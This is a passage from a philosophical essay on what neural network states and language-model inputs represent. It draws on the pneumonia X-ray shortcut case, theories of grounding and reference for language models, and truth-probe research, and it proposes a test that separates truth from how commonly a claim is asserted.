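$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{I(s;r)}{H(s)}, \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{I(s;r)}{H(r)}, \qquad \text{invariance} = 1 - \frac{I(n;r \mid s)}{H(r \mid s)}$$

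Sensitivity is how large a share of the uncertainty about the feature the response removes. Specificity is how large a share of the response's variation the feature explains. Invariance is high if other features explain little of the response's remaining variation once we know the feature. The fourth dimension, functionality, is whether later processes use the response.

The rule that reports pneumonia for every Mount Sinai image and for no NIH image has an invariance to the hospital of 0, and its sensitivity to pneumonia within each hospital is also 0. In the pool of 2018, however, its sensitivity to pneumonia is 0.32 and its specificity is 0.18, which might look respectable for a difficult diagnosis. Pohl and colleagues give a similar example in which only ripe apples are red, so a brain response to colour looks like a response to ripeness until someone shows the subject a ripe green apple.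 We can detect the rule's shortcut with their measures only because we thought to include the hospital among the other features.

### Can the pixels themselves qualify?

All four accounts are about internal states, and an X-ray is an input. Baker and colleagues allow that a system might include its body or even parts of its environment. Harding's criteria can be stretched in a similar way if we treat the patient as the input, the scanner as the upstream part and the network as the downstream part. The image then corresponds to the activity between them. It carries information about pneumonia, the network uses that information, and an image of a healthy patient could lead the network to classify her as ill.

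An account of what the image represents has to include the patient, because an image can misrepresent the patient's lungs but not its own properties, such as a bright spot in the corner.

Extended this way, the criteria suit whole images better than the single values that reach the network, since one pixel carries almost no information about pneumonia and changing it will seldom affect the score much. What an image represents also depends on which network receives it, as it did for the gas reading that went to two models. By the criterion of use, the same X-ray could represent pneumonia to the network that detected pneumonia in 2018 and the hospital to the one that named hospitals. The X-ray carries the same causal information about pneumonia and the hospital in both cases, so the difference must come from the networks.

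Requiring information to be in a usable form raises a similar difficulty. Baker and colleagues say that the signals leaving the retina carry information about which object someone is looking at, but in a form that needs further processing. Raw pixels probably carry information about pneumonia in the same way. If we call that form usable because the trained network can use it, then the image counts as representing pneumonia only because of what the network learned to do.

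### What training rewards

One way to decide between the contents is to look at what the network was trained to do. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the difference between its scores and the labels. If training gives the network a function, as natural selection does on function-based theories of animal signals, its output could represent pneumonia and sometimes be wrong. Harding notes that functions are easier to specify for trained models than for animals, because engineers write down the objective. But many models go through several stages of training with different objectives. The 2018 networks had first learned to classify everyday photographs, and features from that stage may have acquired new uses when the networks were trained on X-rays.

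Even the last stage doesn't clearly favour "pneumonia" over a mixture of pneumonia and hospital. In the pooled data, raising the scores of Mount Sinai images made them match the labels better, so training rewarded the shortcut. In Indiana, the shortcut no longer helped. We can call this a failure if the network's function was to detect pneumonia at any hospital, but the requirement that it work at any hospital came from the researchers' intentions, not the training data.

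Part of the gap between 34.2% and 1.2% may reflect how the hospitals' images were labelled. None of the labels came directly from a diagnosis of the patient. Curators labelled the Indiana images by reading radiologists' reports. A program with handwritten rules labelled the NIH images from their reports, and a program trained on 405 hand-labelled reports labelled the Mount Sinai images from theirs. The Mount Sinai program counted an image as positive whenever a radiologist explicitly mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

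The radiologist's report can also differ from the disease. As Zech and colleagues explain, diagnosing pneumonia requires suitable symptoms as well as a suspicious X-ray. If a healthy patient's X-ray looks suspicious, the report may mention pneumonia and the network may give a high score. That score would match the label even though the patient is healthy. The distance problem therefore also arises at the output. The disease affects training only through the label, much as petrol affects a fuel gauge's needle only through the voltage. So if training fixes the output's content as whatever it directly rewarded, the output represents "the label will be positive".

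Random and systematic errors in the labels have different effects on what a network learns. Suppose that an X-ray always reveals whether someone has pneumonia, and that a clerk flips one label in ten at random. Nothing in the images predicts which labels are wrong, so the best strategy for matching them is still to detect pneumonia. A network that does this agrees with only 90% of the labels but is right about every patient, so it would be odd to call its disagreements with the clerk mistakes. Now suppose instead that the labels come from reports that always mistake a certain harmless shadow for pneumonia. A network can learn this error and match every label. Training rewards the error, so training alone gives us no reason to say that the network is wrong about the shadow.

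Real labels contain both kinds of error. Pedersen and colleagues found a skull X-ray labeled with lung diseases, which looks more like the clerk's error. Liberal reporting at one hospital is more like the shadow. Better labels can reduce the gap. In *Validating the accuracy of deep learning for the diagnosis of pneumonia*, Hofmeister, Garin and colleagues (2024) checked a model against a reference diagnosis based on several kinds of evidence. Such a test can show that a network's scores are wrong about patients even when they match the reports. But it adds a standard after training, and someone has to decide that the network should meet it.

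### Mistakes that look like mixed meanings

In their dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth and philosopher Steve Petersen argue that interpretability research often overlooks this problem. They apply Fodor's example of a cow on a dark night to a neural network, where the cow activates an internal state for horses. A researcher looking for a state that is active only when there is a horse will reject this one or decide that it has several unrelated meanings, even though it might be the horse detector she was looking for, which is sometimes wrong.

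In the X-ray network, a unit might respond to pale patches and to Mount Sinai's metal tokens. It could represent "pneumonia or a Mount Sinai token", or it could represent pneumonia and misrepresent some tokens as pneumonia. The correlations are the same either way. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* proposes looking at what training optimised the unit to do, though Wentworth isn't convinced this is the right solution. One commenter asks whether training optimises single components in this way. A network can work perfectly with units that respond to odd mixtures, provided that the mixtures cancel out in the end. Training corrects the final score, so it may give the output a function without giving one to each unit.

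The argument is about correlation, but it also applies to interventions. If adding a token to the image activates the unit and raises the score, the unit could represent pneumonia and be making a mistake, or it could represent "either pneumonia or a token" and be working correctly. Effects on other outputs, such as the score for nodules, may make one reading more plausible, but they are evidence of how the network uses the unit's state, which goes beyond the state's correlations with the image.

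Another commenter rejects the appeal to function and says the mistake is a failed prediction. Someone who takes a cow for a horse expects to see a horse when she shines a torch on it. If she sees a cow, she was wrong, whatever her brain evolved or was trained to do. If she had expected a horse or a cow with equal confidence, "horse or cow at night" might accurately describe what her state means. This reply has the advantage of basing error on something the system itself can get wrong. Wentworth says that a similar comment, which treats beliefs as predictions of future observations, is closer to his view.

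The reply works less well for the X-ray network, which outputs a score and receives no later data about the patient. It makes no prediction about a later scan or blood test. We could count the score as a prediction of the label, but then the network is right whenever its score matches the label, even if the label is wrong about the patient. We could instead count it as a prediction of what a doctor would find on further examination, but nothing in the network favors this interpretation over the first. The reply suits systems that predict their own future inputs, such as Buckner's animal that expects a decoy to quack, because those inputs show whether the prediction was right.

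A third comment concerns future selection. The network's response to tokens would count as a fault if a hospital noticed that tokens were misleading the network and retrained it so that the response disappeared, but as part of the network's proper work if everyone kept it as it was. The content then seems to depend on whether anyone checks. Buckner's theory avoids this by considering where learning would tend to lead, but a frozen classifier does no learning of its own from which we could work that out.

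### When networks agree

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis* to explain why larger models with different designs and training data tend to represent the same pairs of inputs as similar. The hypothesis is that the models are all approaching a single underlying reality. The usual evidence comes from *kernel alignment*. A researcher calculates how similar each pair of inputs is in one model's representations, does the same for another model, and checks how closely the two sets of similarities match.

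Landau and Keren (2026) reply in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that alignment doesn't determine content. It shows that two models organise their inputs similarly, but not what in the world their states represent or what would count as an error. For example, two networks trained on the 2018 pool might both group X-rays from Mount Sinai together and apart from those from NIH. Their alignment would be high, and both might be using the shortcut. Even if both had instead learned to recognise pneumonia, we could still ask whether their states represented the disease, the pale patches or the radiologist's report.

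Landau and Keren also report an objection by Gröger and colleagues, who found that larger models offer more opportunities for chance similarities. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, much of the alignment disappeared, though some of the more local similarities remained. Landau and Keren recommend studying how states contribute to particular tasks and how other parts of the model use them. They think learning could supply the functions that content requires, as it does on Shea's account.

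Agreement between networks can rule out some explanations. If one network trained only at NIH and another only at Mount Sinai both picked out the same patients in Indiana, neither could have learned to use the difference in pneumonia rates between the two hospitals. They might still share a shortcut that works at both, such as recognizing images from the portable scanners that hospitals use for their sickest patients. Testing networks trained where portable scanners had no connection with illness would help rule out that shortcut. But every network that learned from radiologists' reports could share the radiologists' mistakes, and adding more such networks would make the agreement look stronger without ruling that out.

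## Text given to a language model: writers, the world and the token

A model that learned from the radiologists' reports instead of the X-rays would receive information about patients only through people who had looked at the images, formed opinions and put them into words. Similarly, the world affects most of the text that trains language models through writers, who can be mistaken, joking or selling something. Unlike pixels, text also has a meaning before it reaches any model.

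### One sentence about Lisbon

Suppose that a language model receives the sentence "It rained in Lisbon on Tuesday". Rain fell on the city, a reporter came to believe that it had rained, and she decided to tell her readers in these words. A program called a *tokenizer* then cut her sentence into pieces from a fixed list and replaced each piece with its number on that list. Those numbers are the model's sensor inputs. Each step that led to them is a source:

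| What someone changes | What the model might receive instead |
|---|---|
| The weather, so that Tuesday is dry | "It stayed dry in Lisbon on Tuesday" |
| The reporter's belief, by misinforming her | "It stayed dry in Lisbon on Tuesday", although it rained |
| Her purpose, so that she is advertising a hotel | "Lisbon, where the sun always shines" |
| Her style | "It bucketed down in Lisbon on Tuesday" |
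| The tokenizer | The same sentence as different numbers |

These changes affect different parts of the sentence. If Tuesday had been dry, the sentence wouldn't contain "rained", but it would still contain "Lisbon", because the reporter was writing about that city. The tokenizer affects every number, but under the natural distribution the inputs carry 0 bits about it, because a model normally receives text from only one tokenizer. DNA scored 0 in the fly's neurons for the same reason. The tokenizer also affects how much information a single input can carry. If "Lisbon" isn't on the tokenizer's list, the word might be split into "Lis" and "bon", and "bon" could also come from "ribbon" or "bonfire".

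How much the word "rained" reveals about the weather depends on why someone wrote it. Imagine that it rains on half of all Tuesdays. Half of the sentences about Tuesday's weather come from accurate reports, and half come from novelists who choose the weather by tossing a coin. The word then matches the real weather 75% of the time. With $h$ for the entropy of a two-valued variable, as before,

$$I(\text{weather};\text{word}) = 1 - h(0.25) = 0.19 \text{ bits}$$

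A reader who knows whether a text is a report or a novel gets 1 bit about the weather from the word in a report and 0 in a novel, an average of 0.5. A heading such as "Chapter One" can therefore make the word more informative about the weather, even though the heading itself carries no such information. A language model receives these headings along with the sentence and can learn to combine them, much as a second type of cone helps to separate wavelength from intensity.

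The weather affects the sentence only through the reporter's belief, so the sentence carries at least as much information about her belief as about the weather. This is the distance problem again, but here we already know that the sentence, at least in its English meaning, is about the weather, even though the weather is the more distant cause and never the more informative one. If a leaking gutter had convinced the reporter that it was raining, her sentence would have matched her belief and still been false.

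Some text doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. A rain gauge connected to a model could supply the line "4 mm" without a reporter. By contrast, a language model with no weather data might write "It rained in Lisbon on Tuesday" because someone asked for a sample news item. Different weather on Tuesday wouldn't have changed that sentence, so the sentence carries no causal information about the weather, even though it means the same in English as the reporter's.

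### Public meaning and content for the model

A word's public meaning comes from convention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, point out that sounds and marks have no significance on their own and that the conventions governing them are arbitrary. "Boot" means footwear in Canada but can mean a car's storage space in Britain. Speakers share these conventions whether or not anyone builds a language model.

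Whether a token has the same content for the model is a further question. If an engineer swaps the numbers for "Lisbon" and "Porto" on the tokenizer's list before training begins, the model will learn just as well, because it has never connected either number with anything. If she swaps them after training, the model will answer questions about Lisbon with facts about Porto. After either swap, the same text produces the same numbers, so the inputs carry the same causal information about what people write. But we would naturally say that only the second model receives the wrong number, because of what it learned to do with that number. The public label matters less than the training, as it did for the network trained on a misprinted thermometer.

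This doesn't show that either model's state is about a city in Portugal. A sceptic could say that the first model has only learned which numbers tend to follow which others.

### The vector grounding problem

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) addresses this sceptic. It adapts a problem that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed in 1990. Someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads to more unfamiliar symbols, and nothing connects them to the world. A language model works with *vectors*, which are lists of numbers, but it too seems to have only patterns among words.

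Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this worry in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two castaways on neighbouring islands send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and replies to both castaways. Even if its replies about coconuts fool the castaways, the replies seem to have no meaning beyond what the castaways read into them.

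Part of the confusion in this debate comes from the word "grounding". Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five uses of it. *Referential* grounding connects a representation to a thing in the world, such as "Paris" to the city. *Sensorimotor* grounding connects it to perceptions and movements, such as "football" to the sight of a pitch and the movement of kicking. *Relational* grounding connects words to other words, such as "bachelor" to "unmarried". *Communicative* grounding is what people do in conversation to make sure they understand each other. *Epistemic* grounding connects words to a store of facts, such as the medical rules in MYCIN, an early program for diagnosing blood infections.

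Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves the grounding problem, because every other kind connects representations to further representations, and we would still have to explain how those came to be about anything. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, rejects their solution but agrees on this point.

A causal link between text and the world is easy to find, since people write about what they see. There is also evidence that text preserves a good deal of the world's structure. Coelho Mollo and Millière report that Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave the language model GPT-3 a few colour words with their red, green and blue values, then asked for the values of other colour words. GPT-3 did well, and because it had trained only on text, the text must have carried information about how colours relate to each other. However, web pages also list colour codes,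 so the model may have remembered some of them. Patel and Pavlick's work on directions is harder to explain by memory. They drew small grids in text characters, and GPT-3 could apply words such as "left" and "north" even after they rotated the grid world.

The final version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions for content. A system's internal states must stand in suitable causal-informational relations to the world, and a history of selection must have given them the function of carrying that information. Causal information alone isn't enough, they think, because it is everywhere, even in smoke, and doesn't explain how a state could be wrong. Their theory is based on function, like those of the toad's signal, but the selection happens through training instead of evolution.

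### What training can add

Language models first learn to predict the next token. A prediction succeeds if it matches the text, whether or not the text is true. If a newspaper wrongly reported that it rained in Lisbon, a model succeeds by predicting "rained", even though the city stayed dry.

Coelho Mollo and Millière find a better standard in *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a later stage of training. People rank a model's answers by criteria that usually include truthfulness. A second model learns to predict their rankings, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Whether an answer is true depends on the world. If internal states survive this training because the information they carry helps produce true answers, then on this account they have the function of carrying it, even if the model isn't right most of the time,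 and they misrepresent when they fail.

However, this history seems to be linked to the world through the people who rank the answers. A rater can reward an answer about Tuesday's rain only according to what she believes about Tuesday, and the second model rewards only what it predicts she would prefer. If raters share a mistaken belief, training therefore favours answers that agree with it. A defender could say that approval was only the means by which training selected for truth, as Neander says of the light on a frog's retina. But this works only if the raters are trying to reward true answers, and that intention already has content, like a carmaker's intention that a gauge should show fuel.

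Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the models depend on people, but reply that the question is whether a model's states have meaning of their own, not how they came to have it. Most people can think about enriched uranium only because experts have told them about it, directly or through others, and we don't conclude that their thoughts are meaningless. The reply shows that a state can have meaning even if it depends on a long chain of other people, but not that training on human approval is enough to make a model a thinker, since people who hear about uranium can already think about other things.

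Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that training to predict text may by itself select internal states that track what caused the text. A wet Tuesday in Lisbon can produce a huge variety of sentences about puddles, umbrellas and cancelled matches. A model would need much less capacity to predict them using one internal variable for the rain than to memorise them all. But a single variable would also help it predict the sentences in a novel set in a rainy Lisbon, where there is no actual rain to track. The model saves capacity by tracking what a text describes, whether or not it is real. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves think that prediction alone is enough only in limited domains.

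### Cameras and robots

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that neither a camera nor a body is necessary or sufficient to solve the problem. They imagine an implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does from birth. A network trained on millions of these recordings would connect the word "apple" with many sights and movements. But it would still be predicting the next stretch of a recording of someone else's life, just as a language model predicts the next stretch of text.

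CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions, is in a similar position. SayCan, a 2022 system, connected a language model to a robot. The language model broke a request for an apple into steps, such as finding it and picking it up, and the robot carried them out. Nobody trained the language model on whether the robot succeeded, so on this account the robot's body gave the language model's states no new content.

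In a summary of their paper for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière mention newer robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, that are trained on images and records of action as well as language. Training preserves some of these models' internal states because they help choose actions that bring about a certain result. A webcam over Lisbon would also give a model information about rain without going through a reporter. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's view, what the model represents would still depend on what training had selected its states to do.

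Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on that summary, asks how this differs from an ordinary automatic controller, such as one that keeps an oven at a set temperature. Engineers also tune its states to guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière could allow such a controller some very simple content, because they claim nothing about understanding. In their example, neurons in the visual cortex represent edges without knowing anything about edges. But then having content would not be what makes language models special.

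### Peano and the ants

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, start from words instead of internal states. In their example, you are at a picnic and notice that some ants have left a trail in the sand that looks like "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Just then, your friend Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts you the same sentence. Gödel proved this, not Peano, so Luke has made a false claim about the mathematician Peano, while the ants have claimed nothing.

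Luke's knowledge of Peano doesn't explain the difference, because he has read only one sentence about Peano, and it was wrong. If "Peano" in Luke's text referred to whoever fits Luke's beliefs, it would refer to Gödel. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude, following the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, that it refers to Peano because Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. In other cases people rely on experts to settle what a word refers to, so someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still says something false if they point at an elm and call it a beech.

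A language model receives only strings of symbols, but its words may still refer, because those strings have histories that can connect them to the world even if the model has no access to those histories. Mandelkern and Linzen illustrate this with an imaginary person, Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a screen that shows text and sends his replies. If Izzy learned to converse, most of us would accept that he could refer to Peano.

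Causal informativeness doesn't measure the causal history that matters here. Putnam's Twin Earth is just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers, which people there call "water", has the chemical formula XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have written the same sentences. If we could set the liquid to H₂O or XYZ and watch what people wrote, the word "water" would appear either way, so it would carry 0 bits about which liquid it was. Yet on Putnam's view the word refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth.

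A defender of the grounding claim can point out that "water" does carry information about something, because people wouldn't have used the word if they had been looking at sand. This may explain why the word refers to a liquid, but which of the two liquids it refers to depends on which one was there when people learned to use it. The probability of the word is the same given either liquid, so even the full set of these probabilities can't determine which one it refers to.

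### Belonging and intending

For Mandelkern and Linzen, whether a language model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to the speech community, which they leave open. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) warns against making membership trivial. Putnam required speakers to have certain intentions, such as intending to refer to the same kind of stuff as other people do. An inherited causal link may not be enough unless learning or selection has also given the system functions that involve the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière try to meet this condition.

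Hattiangadi and Schoubye make the point about intentions much more forcefully. In their example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". It turns out to be a cricket bat, and everyone else takes her to mean that. Most people would judge her statement false, so her intention settled what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had good reason to interpret it differently. If a language model produces the same sentence with no intention behind it, nothing makes the sentence about either an animal or a cricket bat.

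Deferring to an earlier speaker helps only in some cases. If Sita overhears someone say that a bat was stuck, she can report the remark and leave the meaning of "bat" to the speaker, but a model that composes a new sentence has no earlier speaker to defer to. The surrounding text often rules out one meaning, but not always. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", the glasses could belong to either woman, and either could be wearing them.

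These cases alone would show only that some outputs are ambiguous, not that they are meaningless. Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore argue more generally that any string could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so even an unambiguous word needs a speaker whose intention determines which conventions apply. If they are right, a model's sentence isn't, strictly speaking, in English, even if it looks like English.

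Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish several kinds of intention. Luke's intention to talk about whoever proved the theorem doesn't determine whom he talks about. A more plausible requirement for reference is that speakers intend, at least implicitly, to use a word as their community does. Young children manage this without any theory of reference, so it can't require much reflection. It is unclear whether a language model can have even this modest intention, which depends on what intending involves. They also mention Lederman and Mahowald, who deny that models belong to our speech communities but hold that the models' words refer anyway, because the models are sensitive to whether their data are intelligible.

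The dispute is mostly about what models write, and it doesn't affect much of what they read. The Lisbon reporter had intentions, so on every view discussed here her sentence is about Lisbon when it reaches the tokenizer. But if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, a model trained on text that another model wrote receives some inputs with no public meaning, even if they are identical to a reporter's sentences and so no test of the inputs could tell them apart.

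### Encoding without representing

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, explains more precisely how a state could carry information without representing anything, by distinguishing three things. *Natural information* is the kind that smoke carries about fire. A *statistical encoding* is a state, such as a vector in a language model, that compresses regularities in data. A *content-manipulable representation* also stands for something, later operations are sensitive to what it stands for, and it can be wrong in a way that counts as failure within the system's own organisation, not just in an observer's judgement.

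A system can have high mutual information with a variable and still have no state that represents it. After "It rained in Lisbon", a language model makes "umbrella" more probable. On Wu's view, the state behind this change is a representation only if the model responds to what "rained" is about. If the model responds only to the word's position among other words, the state is an encoding, however complex.

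Wu argues that existing theories can't explain how a system first comes to have representations, because each relies at some step on concepts that apply only to systems that already have representations. In Dretske's theory, for example, a state acquires the function of indicating something during a learning period, but the learner must already be organised to use that state as an indicator. The same question arises for a language model, whose training selects states that later layers can use. If we say that those layers use information about rain, and don't just perform further calculations, we seem to assume part of what we wanted to explain.

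It is hard to tell in practice whether a model responds to content or only to position. Whenever a network responds to what it reads, it is also responding to a pattern of numbers, so both descriptions can fit the same calculation. Wu's third mark is more demanding because it requires some sign that the system itself treats a false sentence differently from a true one. Researchers have looked for such signs in cases where the text might not match the facts.

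### Othello and truth probes

The first well-known case was Othello-GPT, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2023. It learned only to predict moves in written records of Othello games, without being given the rules or shown a board. As Coelho Mollo and Millière describe, Nanda and colleagues then found patterns in its activity that encoded whether each square was empty or held one of the current player's discs or the opponent's. When they changed the activity to flip a disc from the opponent's to the current player's, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board.

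This is good evidence that the model uses an internal record of the position. It tells us little about the inputs, because anyone who knows the rules can work out the position from the list of moves. A single token names only one move, so most of the information lies in the sequence. The experiment also can't separate the text from the world. If someone knocks a disc off the table, the written record stays the same, and a program can produce legal games without any board. A record of legal moves determines the position it describes, so it can't be wrong about that position the way a news report can be wrong about the weather.

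Researchers have trained probes to distinguish ordinary true sentences from false ones using a model's internal activity. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) reviews the results. The probes work fairly well for simple, frequently mentioned facts, but Marks and Tegmark found in 2024 that the pattern that marks truth can shift when a sentence contains a negation. Other work suggests that a probe may pick up peculiarities of its dataset. Li and colleagues made models' answers more truthful by shifting their activity along the "true" direction, which is evidence that the models use that direction. But Liu and colleagues found that a model's answer sometimes disagrees with what its internal activity appears to encode.

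A probe could also succeed by detecting style. Encyclopedias are more reliable than casual social media posts and use different words, so a model could respond to formal wording, as the X-ray networks responded to the hospital. Research from 2024 linked models' truthful behaviour to "personas" of this kind. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* presents evidence that models also acquire a dimension for truth that doesn't depend on vocabulary, though this takes more training. The finding concerns internal states, but if it is right, the input text must contain some cue to truth besides its wording.

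*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) measured how well one such direction ranks true statements above false ones in small language models. The AUC was 0.795 on CounterFact, a dataset that pairs facts with altered versions, and 0.656 on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. Adding other properties of the activity raised the AUC by at most 0.02. For facts that the models didn't seem to have learned, true and false statements overlapped.

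The paper attributes the difference between the datasets to how well the models have learned the facts. The difference could also arise if the direction tracks how often people assert a statement. Hardly anyone asserts the altered facts in CounterFact, so such a direction would do well there. It would do worse on TruthfulQA, where many of the false answers are things people often say. The two AUCs aren't enough to determine which explanation is right, or how much each contributes.

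### True, or often said

A probe can look very good while following only common assertion. Suppose that people often assert 90% of the true sentences in a test set and 10% of the false ones. A probe that detects nothing except whether people often assert a sentence will rank 81% of the pairs correctly and tie on another 18%, for an AUC of 0.90. A better test would include equal numbers of four kinds of sentence:

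| | People often assert it | People rarely assert it |
|---|---|---|
| True | "Lisbon is the capital of Portugal" | "Lisbon is further west than Dublin" |
| False | "The colour red makes bulls angry" | "Lisbon is the capital of Norway" |

On this set, a probe that tracks only what people commonly assert scores 0.5, and one that tracks truth scores 1. The design removes the correlation between common assertion and truth, just as presenting gases in random order removes the one between gas and date.

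Rare truths are difficult to test because, if a model's activity doesn't separate them from rare falsehoods, the activity may reflect how commonly a claim is asserted, or the model may never have learned the facts. Researchers could use facts that the model can work out from others it has learned. For example, many pages give the longitudes of Lisbon and Dublin, even if few compare them. A model that classified such comparisons correctly couldn't be relying on how often people had made them.

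Learning to predict text might favour truth over mere frequency because true claims tend to occur together in documents. If half of all documents come from careful writers, who are right 95% of the time, and half from careless writers, who are right 50% of the time, then the next claim in a document has a 79% chance of being true after a true sentence and a 54% chance after a false one. A model that registers whether a sentence is true can therefore better predict the rest of the document, even if careful and careless writers use the same style.

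However, a sentence's agreement with careful writers is what helps with these predictions, and careful writers can all be wrong. Until the 1980s, doctors generally blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid, but we now know that a bacterium causes many of them. A model trained only on older text could have an internal state that sorts medical claims as the best doctors of the time did, grouping the stress theory with the true ones. That state is wrong about ulcers if it represents truth, but right if it represents what careful writers assert.

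Removing the bacterium that causes many ulcers would have prevented them, but it wouldn't have changed what doctors wrote about their cause, because they weren't looking for a bacterium. This intervention therefore gives us no reason to say that the model's state represents the true cause rather than the one doctors described. On most subjects, what careful writers assert does depend on the facts, so the older text carries a great deal of causal information about the world. But that information reaches the model only through the writers, so the state can never carry more of it about the facts than about everything they wrote. Training on human feedback could give us a reason to call the state mistaken if the raters knew about the bacterium, but raters in 1970 would have rewarded the same answer the textbooks gave.
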